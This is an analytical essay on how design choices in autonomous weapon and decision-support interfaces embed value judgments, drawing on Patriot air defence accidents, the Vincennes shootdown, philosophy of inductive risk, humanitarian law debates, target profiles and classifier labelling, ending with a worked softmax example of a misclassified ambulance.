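# Value judgments in the design of operator interfaces for autonomous weapons

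## The operator's interface and the system behind it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and rockets, which leave too little time for a person to handle each step. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that existing systems mostly attack predefined material targets under strict limits.

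The operator of such a weapon usually depends on a human-machine interface, which consists of the displays, alerts and controls that let a person receive information from a system and direct it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the interface as the physical link between the operator and the system. The system behind the interface includes sensors, software and stored data, and other people decided most of what these can do before the operator began using them.

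The definition requires neither artificial intelligence nor the absence of a human. The US Department of Defense's wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input. Some classifications even include landmines.

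A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these systems from autonomous weapon systems by how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. The same mistake in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on the output. Decision-support systems are also used more widely, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage after an attack, whereas autonomous weapon systems operate only in the attack phase.

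### One console, two kinds of system

The Patriot, an American air and missile defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984, shows how slight this distinction can be in practice. A Patriot fire unit has a radar, missile launchers and an engagement control station, a shelter where two operators sit at consoles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains its two modes. In semi-automatic mode the computer assists but the weapon fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

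A Patriot operator switches between semi-automatic and automatic mode at the console. Both modes use the same radar, track symbols, and computer ranking of threats. The same equipment therefore serves as a decision-support system in semi-automatic mode and as an autonomous weapon system in automatic mode. Blanchard and Bruun use Patriot to argue that any distinction between the two must be based on how a unit configures and commands a system, not on its hardware alone.

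Newer weapons raise the same difficulty. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed the drone as having an operator who supervises it and can intervene, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on each engagement.

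### An engagement from sensor to log

The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), a publicly released field manual, describes the Patriot console in enough detail to follow one engagement through it. Raytheon, the manufacturer, has since developed a display with three-dimensional visuals, according to COTS Journal's *Patriot air and missile defense system upgrading to gamer-style interface*, so the details below describe the older console. Engineers built some of these details into the hardware and software. The battalion and crew set others when they loaded data before operations, a phase the manual calls initialization.

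**Sensing.** The radar steers its beam electronically across a sector of sky. Its engineers decided which echoes deserve attention. One component cancels returns from stationary objects, so only returns from moving objects are processed further. During initialization, the crew enters the unit's location, the areas to watch and the terrain that blocks the radar's view. During operations, an operator can reduce or reshape the coverage zone, lower the transmitting power or stop the radar from transmitting, but these controls do not add a new kind of sensor.

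**Classification.** The system then has to identify each moving object, or "track", and determine whose it is. It relies partly on identification friend or foe, a radio query that friendly aircraft can answer. The console sorts aircraft into friendly, unknown and hostile, which course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) show as green, amber and red. An operator can send a new query, inspect the track's flight history, assign an identity by hand or drop the track. The designers chose these categories, and none of the three is specifically for airliners.

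**Threshold.** A decision threshold is the score above which a system labels, displays or engages an object as a target. Patriot's software evaluates the tracks, determines which are hostile and threatening, and puts them in order for engagement. The battalion's stored data include the location, size and value of the assets it defends. An operator's control over all this is coarser. It consists largely of a setting called weapon control status, with three positions:

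- "Weapons hold" permits fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- "Weapons tight" permits fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- "Weapons free" permits fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

This setting is a rule rather than a score, but it has a similar effect. Changing it from "tight" to "free" permits an attack on an unknown aircraft that was off limits, although nothing about the aircraft or its radar return has changed.

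Operators have a good deal of freedom over what the display shows, within the options the designers provided. They can choose among eight kinds of map overlay and thirteen categories of track information, including altitude bands, predicted intercept points and threat level. They can also magnify the picture or call up tables. When they acknowledge an alert, it disappears from the screen and any alarm stops.

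In semi-automatic mode the operator approves an engagement by pressing a switch. In automatic mode the operator can veto an engagement with controls that prevent or stop it. "Engage hold" bars automatic launches against a chosen target. "Cease fire" also inhibits engagement of that target but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" commands them to self-destruct.

**Attack.** An operator can set the method of fire to a single shot followed by a look at the result, two shots with a delay, or two in quick succession. After launch, the main remaining choice is whether to abort. In PAC-3, a later version of the system, the missile uses its own seeker to find the target on the final approach, so part of the target selection takes place away from the console.

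**Log.** The 1997 equipment has a printer that produces selected tables, fault data and messages when an operator presses a key. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2*, a handbook on air defence, also lists an embedded data recorder in the control station. Operators cannot later recover data that the system did not store, although they can add their recollections.

Decisions made years before an engagement can therefore contribute to an accident. Ding (2024) examined four cases of military software in use, including Patriot's shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003, and concluded that earlier choices by senior procurement officials and defence contractors were central to how software contributed to accident risk. In Patriot's case, Ding points to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during development. The operators may still have made errors, but an inquiry confined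 to the last few minutes at the console will miss part of the cause.

### What "in the loop" leaves out

Writers on autonomous weapons commonly sort them by the operator's place in a decision "loop". The operator is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until the operator acts, and on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while the operator watches and can intervene. The operator is out of the loop if nobody supervises the attack or can stop it. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then strikes), which can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without operator control.

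These labels describe what a person's action or failure to act will do, but not what the person understands. The second Patriot accident of the 2003 Iraq war shows why that matters. After a Patriot unit had shot down a British Tornado, commanders ordered the launchers to standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check again before firing. Then the radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead.

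The false track led to a launch only after a human decision, so this was nominally control in the loop. Hawley reports that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley regards that finding as hindsight bias, because the crews had acted as they had learned to from their training and the command climate.

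Engineers also use "out of the loop" in a different sense, to describe an operator who has been monitoring a machine passively and cannot regain an understanding of events quickly enough when something goes wrong. An operator whose assigned role is "on the loop" can therefore be out of the loop in this sense. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this problem harder to notice.

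Research on situation awareness offers a better vocabulary. Puscas describes three levels of situation awareness. At the first, perception, the operator sees a track, its position and its speed. At the second, comprehension, the operator grasps what the track means for the unit's task. At the third, projection, the operator estimates what will happen next. In the F-18 case, the tactical director perceived the track on the system, but the track was false, so the director misunderstood the situation. Projection also failed, because the director did not foresee what the order would lead to. A clearer symbol on the screen might have improved perception without improving projection.

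Puscas pairs this account of the operator with three properties of the machine:

- **Observability** means that the operator can monitor the system's status.
- **Predictability** means that the operator can understand how it will behave.
- **Directability** means that the operator can influence it.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Patriot's launchers responded to the order at once, so they were directable in a narrow sense, but the person who gave the order did not predict the response. The number of buttons is also a poor measure of directability. The Army manual lists dozens of controls, yet Hawley complains that the automatic mode offers few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. The two accounts are compatible because many of the buttons alter the display, prepare the equipment or halt an engagement,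 and few let a person correct the computer's reasoning as it proceeds.

### The legal duties behind the decision

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three main duties on those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or the harm would be disproportionate.

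These duties bind people, and a weapon cannot take them over. They are hard to fulfil because, as Boulanin and colleagues explain, whoever activates an autonomous weapon system does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The system works from a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that it treats as indicating a target. A profile can specify speed or heat, but judging proportionality requires comparing civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. Circumstances can also change after activation. A house stops being a military objective when enemy troops leave it, and civilians may move in next door.

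Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Some say it begins when the system detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. On their reading, more depends on the judgment of the person who switches the weapon on, because that judgment has to hold for as long as the weapon operates and for everything that may come within its reach.

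### Meaningful human control

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Much of that debate has centred on "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign organisation Article 36 introduced. The idea is that people must have enough information, time and power to direct a use of force and to answer for it. Puscas observes that the term has been influential but remains ambiguous in theory, practice and law. The United States instead uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It has defended the vagueness of this phrase by arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

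The dispute is about substance as well as wording. At the expert workshop behind the SIPRI and ICRC study, one group held that the obstacles are technical and that users will need to exercise less control during an attack as weapons become more sophisticated. The other group held that the law demands judgments about context and value that only people can make, however capable the machine is. A stricter ethical position requires a person to reason affirmatively about every use of force, which would rule out nearly all autonomous weapon systems that endanger people. Under this position, it is unclear whether approving a machine's proposal, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, counts as reasoning about it.

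Boulanin and colleagues found that both groups at the workshop could still agree on three minimum kinds of control. The first is control over the weapon's parameters, which include the types of target it may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and mechanisms that shut it down if something fails. The second is control over the environment of use, for example by operating only where civilians are absent or by warning civil aircraft and ships to stay away. The third is control through human-machine interaction, which allows a person to supervise the weapon and intervene.

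When one kind of control is weak, another needs to be stronger. If a system can attack only incoming missiles, over an area closed to civil traffic, its supervisor has comparatively little to judge. A system that may attack a bridge, which is a military objective only in some circumstances, needs close control of the surroundings while it operates. The study concludes that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

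They also report that people supervise autonomous systems badly, because human attention is neither constant nor consistent. One response is to add people. A formula they cite from research on military robots requires one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer, so a single armed vehicle with one payload would need three people. But adding people does not by itself ensure that they understand the system. US air and missile defence systems have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", and in Hawley's experience officials could declare it met with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

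## When a design choice is a value judgment

Patriot's designers gave its console no separate category for airliners. Some design decisions are pure engineering. Others are value choices, which facts and engineering cannot settle because they depend on how someone weighs harms, risks or duties. A value choice that also imposes risk or authority on other people is a political choice, so it matters who was entitled to make it.

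The main argument that technical work involves value choices comes from the philosophy of science. Philosophers call it the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

### The argument from error

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out the argument in a few paragraphs. Other philosophers had already pointed out that values influence which problems scientists study, and that scientists are people with preferences. Rudner thought both points too weak. Scientists choose a problem before the research starts, and a good scientist tries to keep personal preferences out of it. Rudner's claim was that even a perfectly impartial scientist has to make value judgments to do the work at all. The steps are:

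1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
5. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves a value judgment.

Rudner compared a test that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a test that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. A sensible inspector demands much stronger evidence about the drug, although the statistics work the same way in both cases. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously framed the question that way.

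In air defence, the hypothesis might be that an approaching aircraft is hostile. If the unit wrongly accepts it, an airliner's passengers may be killed, and if the unit wrongly rejects it, the people it protects may be killed. Radar data help establish how likely each mistake is, but not how to weigh one group's deaths against the other's. Rudner's first premise is also easier to defend here than in science, because a scientist can leave a question open for years, whereas an air defence unit must fire or hold fire before the aircraft arrives.

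Rudner looked at the last step of an inquiry, accepting a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the same kind of risk much earlier, in the choice of method, the labelling of data and the interpretation of results. The main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and mounted samples of the rats' livers on slides. Regulators relied heavily on the results.

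Pathologists have evaluated the slides from the female rats at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. Each evaluation produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 evaluation disagreed so much that they voted, and took four votes as a consensus. Maine relaxed its regulation afterwards.

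A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will produce few false positives but more false negatives, making dioxin look safer than it is. The opposite habit will make it look more dangerous than it is and may impose needless costs on industry. Disagreement among pathologists does not prove that their values affected the counts, since experts can see different things in an ambiguous slide. Douglas is concerned with what the pathologists ought to consider. They knew what regulators would use the numbers for, and hiding the dose from them would not have worked completely, because liver damage visible under the microscope identified the rats on higher doses.

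In Douglas's account, values have only an indirect role. They help determine how much evidence is enough, but they never count as evidence. A commander's fear of an attack is a reason to take a weak radar signal seriously, but it does not make the aircraft any more likely to be hostile.

The people who label images to train a weapon's software are in much the same position as the pathologists. Some pictures will show a person carrying a long object that could be a rifle or a tool. If the labelers are told to mark doubtful objects as weapons, the software will miss fewer armed people but misidentify more farmers as armed. Years later, an operator will see a score that reflects this instruction, with no sign that anyone gave it.

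### Reporting the probability instead

The best-known reply to Rudner is Jeffrey's proposal, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), that experts should report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do about it.

Jeffrey illustrated the division of labour with a skater on a frozen lake. Suppose the odds are four to one that the ice will hold, and that an afternoon's skating would be as good as a soaking would be bad. Multiplying each outcome's value by its odds gives 4 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the skater should try the ice. If the skater thought a soaking ten times as bad, the sum would be 4 − 10 = −6, and the skater should stay off. An expert on ice can supply the odds without knowing how bad the skater thinks a soaking would be.

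Jeffrey's stronger point concerns experts whose findings have several uses. A laboratory tests for live virus in a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it applies one standard to both uses. Even the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone whose decision calls for a looser one. If the laboratory instead reports a single probability that the batch contains live virus, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own standard.

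Many designers of military displays would like to say that their software only shows "hostile, 87%", and that the value judgment belongs to whoever reads it. They would be partly right, because software that reports only "hostile" applies one standard of certainty everywhere, over an empty desert as well as beside a civil air route. If the display shows the probability, a commander can demand more certainty near the air route.

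But several value choices remain with the designer. Rudner had already answered part of the objection in 1953. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 87% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 87%, and so must have judged the evidence for it good enough. Jeffrey replied that experts should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that this was among the most serious difficulties for his view. The exchange matters for a targeting display because an 87% score may be accurate for the images in a test set and badly wrong for a different region or season. Someone has to decide whether the number is trustworthy enough to show to a person who may act on it within seconds.

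Douglas adds that the person who receives the final number never learns of the risky decisions made earlier in an inquiry, and so cannot weigh them. The Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), an essay by the law professor Mitt Regan, gives examples from decision-support systems like those Israel has used in Gaza. These include the choice of features that lead software to classify someone as a Hamas militant, and of the data from which it learned to estimate how many people are in a building. An operator who sees a percentage can reject it, but cannot tell from it how other features or data would have changed the result.

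The form of the message is another value choice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but rebuilds it, partly from the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. Steele concludes that advisers cannot avoid value judgments, for practical reasons. Display designers also have to choose a form, such as an exact percentage, a range or a word like "likely". They can write "87% hostile" or "13% chance that this is not hostile", which are equivalent but may affect a tired operator differently.

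In an autonomous weapon system, the reply fails for a simpler reason. Jeffrey's division of labour requires someone to receive the probability and then decide. A weapon that fires by itself when its score passes a certain level does so whether or not anyone has read the score, so someone must have decided beforehand how much certainty is enough. Displaying the score may help a supervisor intervene, but it does not let the supervisor make that earlier decision.

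### Politics in artefacts

The argument from error concerns uncertain claims, but designers also decide things that are not claims, such as what a machine does when nobody touches it. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a broader account in the 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which described two ways technology can be political. The design of a device can settle a dispute within a community, or a technology can require, or fit best with, a particular form of authority. Winner's example of the second was the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that it requires a strict, centralised chain of command.

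One example in Winner's essay shows that a design can exclude people whether or not anyone intended it. Builders long put up buildings with stairs that kept out people in wheelchairs, mostly out of neglect. This example is more useful than his most famous one, a set of low bridges on Long Island, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. The planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered the bridges built low so that buses carrying poor and Black passengers could not reach the beaches, but later scholars disputed that story.

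Patriot's operating mode similarly determines who is at risk when an operator is too slow, even if the person who selected the mode was thinking only about reaction times. In semi-automatic mode, a slow operator leaves the missile unfired, which endangers the people the battery defends. In automatic mode, the system fires even if the operator has not acted, which endangers anyone in an aircraft that the system has misidentified.

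Wood's chapter *Power and politics in the design of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons* (2026) applies this kind of reading to weapons, asking who a weapon was designed for, which safeguards it has and whom they protect. Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that states that want to show their commitment to human rights and innocent lives must meet four design requirements: predictability, governability, responsibility and traceability. The first two resemble Puscas's predictability and directability. Responsibility concerns who answers for what the weapon did, and traceability concerns whether investigators can reconstruct it.

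A design does not always show what its designers valued. A missing safeguard may mean that they did not care about the people it would have protected, or that the processor was too slow, the budget ran out or nobody thought of it. The finished weapon looks the same in each case, so it is better evidence of who carries a risk than of what the designers believed.

### A four-question test

If every uncertain decision involves a value judgment, the argument from error may apply too widely to be useful. *The scope and force of epistemic risk* (2016), a blog post about the argument, reports that the philosopher Joyce Havstad raised this worry. Havstad wanted to identify the very risky decisions that people make without enough ethical thought, and an argument that covers nearly every decision does not help with that. Designing a weapon's interface involves many decisions, and no ministry can debate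 each one.

Four questions can help distinguish design choices that are value judgments from those that are not. They draw on the arguments above, but none of the authors proposes them as a set.

1. **Would equally competent engineers with different values choose differently?** If they would not, the choice is technical. If they would, it is a value choice.
2. **Does the choice shift risk from one group to another?** If it does, it is a political choice as well.
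3. **Does the law, or a lawful order, already settle it?** If so, the designer's job is to carry out a decision that someone with authority has made.
4. **Can the operator see the choice and reverse it?** If not, the designer's answer binds everyone who uses the weapon, and it needs more scrutiny before the weapon enters service.

The third and fourth questions help establish who should decide and how much depends on getting the decision right in advance, but they do not affect whether values are involved.

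The smallest readable font size depends on viewing distance, lighting and eyesight, which engineers can measure. If operators must be able to read a track number from their seats, competent engineers should choose about the same size whatever their values. Operators can see the result and may be able to change it. Font size becomes a value choice only when space runs out, for example if larger type for a target's speed pushes a warning about a nearby civil air route off the screen.

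**An alert sound.** Engineers can also measure whether a crew will hear an alarm over a generator, but deciding which events should trigger it is harder. Suppose it sounds when a missile approaches the battery, but not when a track marked hostile enters a civil air route. It then helps the crew notice danger to itself but not to airline passengers. This choice shifts risk towards the passengers, and an engineer who worried more about them would choose differently. The legal duty to take feasible precautions is relevant but does not specify alarms. The fourth question is the most revealing here, because an operator can silence an alarm that sounds but is unlikely to notice that the designers left one out.

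One designer might make the symbol for unknown aircraft look similar to the hostile one so that the crew does not overlook an attacker. Another might make it neutral so that nobody treats a missing radio reply as a sign of hostility. Experiments could show how often operators make each mistake with each symbol, but choosing between the symbols also requires a political judgment about how many missed attackers would be as bad as one airliner shot down. If a military standard fixes the symbol, the people who wrote the standard made that judgment.

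A display might use the same "unknown" symbol for an aircraft that nobody has queried yet and one that has failed to answer several times, so the operator may not be able to tell them apart. Under Patriot's "weapons free" setting, a crew may attack either. The category and its firing rule therefore matter more than the symbol's colour.

### What the law leaves open

International humanitarian law has already made some of the value judgments. For example, no designer may decide that a weapon should target civilians. But the law leaves others open, because its tests of "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions don't include numbers that a programmer could use. According to SIPRI (2025), no legally binding international rules dealt specifically with military AI as of July 2025.

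The law also permits force against lawful targets without requiring it. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) centre their case against autonomous weapons on this point. They accept for the sake of argument that such weapons might obey the law better than soldiers do, but worry that the weapons would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows. They recall George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, in which he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench while holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell did not feel like shooting at someone so visibly a fellow creature.

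Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that a person must keep the ability to hold back at the last moment. They acknowledge a difficulty for views like theirs: if programmers direct a weapon only at lawful targets, it is not obvious how their decision differs morally from a soldier's. The objection about law fails however this difficulty is resolved, because a target profile that includes every lawful target and one that includes only some of them can both be legal. Someone still has to choose between them, and the law does not determine which to prefer.

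### Usability

Another objection is that interface problems are usability problems, which specialists can solve by testing. The USS *Vincennes* incident seems at first to support this. In 1988 the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Lieber Institute essay, the ship's equipment correctly indicated that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, and the captain authorised two missiles. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to compare readings and calculate the rate themselves during a firefight with Iranian speedboats.

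The official investigation blamed human error under stress. Later research on the ship's software found that a systems engineer had suggested displaying the rate of change, but the developers had not adopted the idea. Engineers should agree, whatever their values, that mental arithmetic during a battle invites mistakes. Whether the improvement was worth the money, time or screen space is a question of values, because the people most exposed to the mistake were airline passengers with no part in the project. Regan does not give the developers' reasons, so the episode is not evidence that they were indifferent to those passengers.

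Usability testing also requires choosing a task. A console with few steps will do well if the task is to engage an incoming missile quickly, but it may do badly if the task is to discover that the computer has misidentified an airliner. Specialists can measure performance on both tasks, but they cannot determine from the measurements how much speed to give up for a better chance of catching the error.

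### Judging weapons by performance

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and stays calm. Real soldiers have cognitive biases and get frightened and tired. Heller therefore expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with humanitarian law better than people do. If they do, insisting on a human in the decision for moral reasons would lead to more civilian deaths.

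In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist of war Neil Renic reply to Heller. Their moral objection is that war cannot be judged by technical effectiveness alone. They argue that killing has a meaning a machine cannot grasp, and that the law assumes human agents who can understand what they do and take responsibility for it. They also object that Heller compares real soldiers with an imagined machine, and they point out that some of Heller's evidence came from companies selling the technology. One figure, of nearly 95% certainty in detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

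They also argue that critics should look at what such systems do in practice. Their example is Project Maven, an American programme that militaries use as a decision-support system. One account they cite describes people authorising as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that governments should distrust company claims and must carry out their own legal reviews. The rejoinder also makes the standard more precise by saying that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it can prove that the weapon would comply with humanitarian law there at least as well as human soldiers. Heller thinks this standard could be met fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. Heller answers the moral objection by arguing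 that Schwarz and Renic never explain why a human decision to kill makes war less brutal. Heller also argues that much of humanitarian law depends on visible facts, such as whether a soldier has raised a white flag, and that machines may learn to recognise these.

Schwarz and Renic are right about the evidence, since a product's results in a shopping mall are little guide to how it would perform on a battlefield. Heller's standard is still reasonable, and one advantage is that experience could prove the prediction wrong. The moral disagreement is harder to resolve with data. Someone who thinks that killing without human judgment is wrong in itself will not change their mind because the error rate falls, but they must accept that more people might die as a result of their position.

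Even if Heller is right about all of this, designers and governments still have to make value judgments, because they must choose a standard for measuring performance. Two systems may each classify 95 objects out of 100 correctly, but they are not equivalent if one mistakes five civilians for fighters and the other misses five tanks. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* makes the related point that a weapon is reliable only for a given task and in the hands of a given user. A state that wants to meet Heller's burden of proof must therefore decide which combat situations to test, which soldiers to compare the weapon with, and how many missed attackers it would accept to spare one civilian.

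## What the system senses and can recognise

A weapon cannot distinguish between two objects that produce the same sensor readings, even if their legal status differs. The choice of sensors therefore sets a limit that better software or a better display cannot remove. The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists phenomena that trigger autonomous weapons, including heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight and sound, none of which is a legal category.

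In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick the idea that knowledge has to "track" the facts. On this view, a soldier knows that someone is a civilian only if the soldier would have believed otherwise had the person not been one. We can test a sensor the same way, by asking whether its reading would change if the legal status of the person or object changed.

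| Sensor | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Position, speed, direction and sometimes rough size or shape | Painted markings, who is inside a vehicle, whether the crew wants to surrender |
| Infrared | Warm engines and bodies, by night as well as by day | Most colours and emblems, and whether a warm body belongs to a soldier or a civilian |
| Video | Shape, colour, markings, gestures and visible weapons | Anything behind smoke, darkness or a roof, and what a gesture means |
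| Signals data | Which phone or radio is transmitting, from where and to whom | Who is holding the device and why, and anyone who has no device |

Combining sensors helps when they have different weaknesses. A camera may show a red cross on a vehicle that appears on radar only as a moving object. But no combination measures intention, and legal status sometimes depends on it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft could look identical on video whether the thief wants to sell the weapons or help the enemy, but only a thief who is helping the enemy can lose protection from attack, and only for as long as the theft lasts.

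Designers also have to consider weight, cost and weather. A small drone may have room for only one camera. An infrared camera will work at night, but its picture will not show the operator a red cross that a colour camera would have shown.

### Matching a profile and being a lawful target

Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes of Article 36 have developed the idea of the target profile to discuss these limits. In the podcast *Target profiles and labels*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) describe a profile as something that is supposed to match an intended target. The match is rarely exact, because a profile only approximates what its designers had in mind.

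In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), Moyes examines the simplest case, the landmine. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150. Designers meant the anti-personnel mine for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat also matches its target profile, because a mine with only a pressure sensor can detect targets only by weight.

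More elaborate weapons have the same problem to a lesser degree. A narrow profile will miss some intended targets, and a broad one will include more things nobody meant to attack. Moyes's example is a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If it can strike once in an area with four military vehicles and sixteen civilian ones, and is equally likely to encounter any of them, its chance of hitting a military vehicle is one in five. If the civilian vehicles leave, the same weapon is certain to hit a military one.

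Moyes concludes that commanders need to know everything that falls within a profile, including what they do not intend to attack. So if engineers test the engine-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles, they should not tell a commander that it targets only armoured vehicles, because they have not found out what else sets it off.

Even a profile that matched the designers' intention perfectly could select an unlawful target. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, but other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC describes a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which could easily strike similar trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting. A truck also stops being a military objective once it returns to civilian use, but its shape and engine heat stay the same. The ICRC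 therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, whose status changes less.

Lawyers disagree about how specific a profile has to be. According to SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, some experts think very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each target in context, while others say the law gives armed forces broad discretion.

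### Who makes the categories

Many newer systems use a classifier, which is software trained on labelled examples to assign each object to one of a list of classes. The military customer usually says what the software should find, and developers turn that into the list. Annotators then label thousands of images or recordings. Developers treat these labels as "ground truth", or correct answers, and use them both to train the software and to score it.

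Labels for types of tank can be real ground truth, because an analyst can check a photograph against a known vehicle. A label such as "fighter" records someone's judgment about a person whom the annotator may never be able to identify. Devitt describes a soldier who decides that someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, is helping them. The soldier may be right, but only by luck, since the charity also treats fighters. An annotator could make the same lucky guess, and the label would look as reliable as any other.

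Military records can contain assumptions about who is a combatant. Moyes cites suggestions that American assessments of drone strikes could assume "military-age" men to be combatants. If developers used such assessments as labels, the software would reproduce the assumption. A test against the same records would then count the resulting mistakes as correct answers, so a high score would not show that the software could identify combatants reliably.

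Developers also rely on proxies, which are things they can measure in place of things they cannot. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) gives the civilian example of using postcodes to estimate income. Using age, gender or race as a proxy for combatant status is dangerous. Removing those details from the data may not solve the problem, because machine learning can find other patterns that correlate with them.

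What a system recognises also depends on which places its data covers. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that software meant to identify protected buildings might treat Western church architecture as typical of them all. A tool trained on rural scenes may do badly in a city. More data from the same sources will not necessarily help. If an army has watched one district more closely than others, it will have found more of its targets there, so even an accurate record of those targets will make the district look unusually hostile.

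Machine learning also makes it harder for a commander to know what is in a profile. Moyes (2019) argues for prohibiting weapons whose profiles are built by machine learning in a way that leaves commanders not knowing what triggers an attack. A commander using a landmine can at least know that weight triggers it.

### An ambulance with no class

An invented example shows how a missing class affects the operator. Suppose developers train a classifier on three classes: tank, armoured personnel carrier and military truck. The software calculates a raw score for each class. A standard function, softmax, then converts the scores to percentages by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

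An ambulance on a truck chassis drives into view. It looks more like a truck than anything else on the list, so the raw scores are 1 for tank, 2 for carrier and 4 for truck. Raising *e* to each score gives about 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, which add up to 64.7. The software divides each number by that total and gives about 4% for tank, 11% for carrier and 84% for truck.

The operator sees a box around the vehicle with the label "military truck, 84%". The figure means only that "truck" scored much higher than the other two classes, not that the vehicle has an 84% chance of being a military truck. The percentages for the three classes always add up to 100, so they cannot show that all three might be wrong. If the developers had included an ambulance class that scored 5, with the other scores unchanged, the result would have been about 70% ambulance and 26% military truck.

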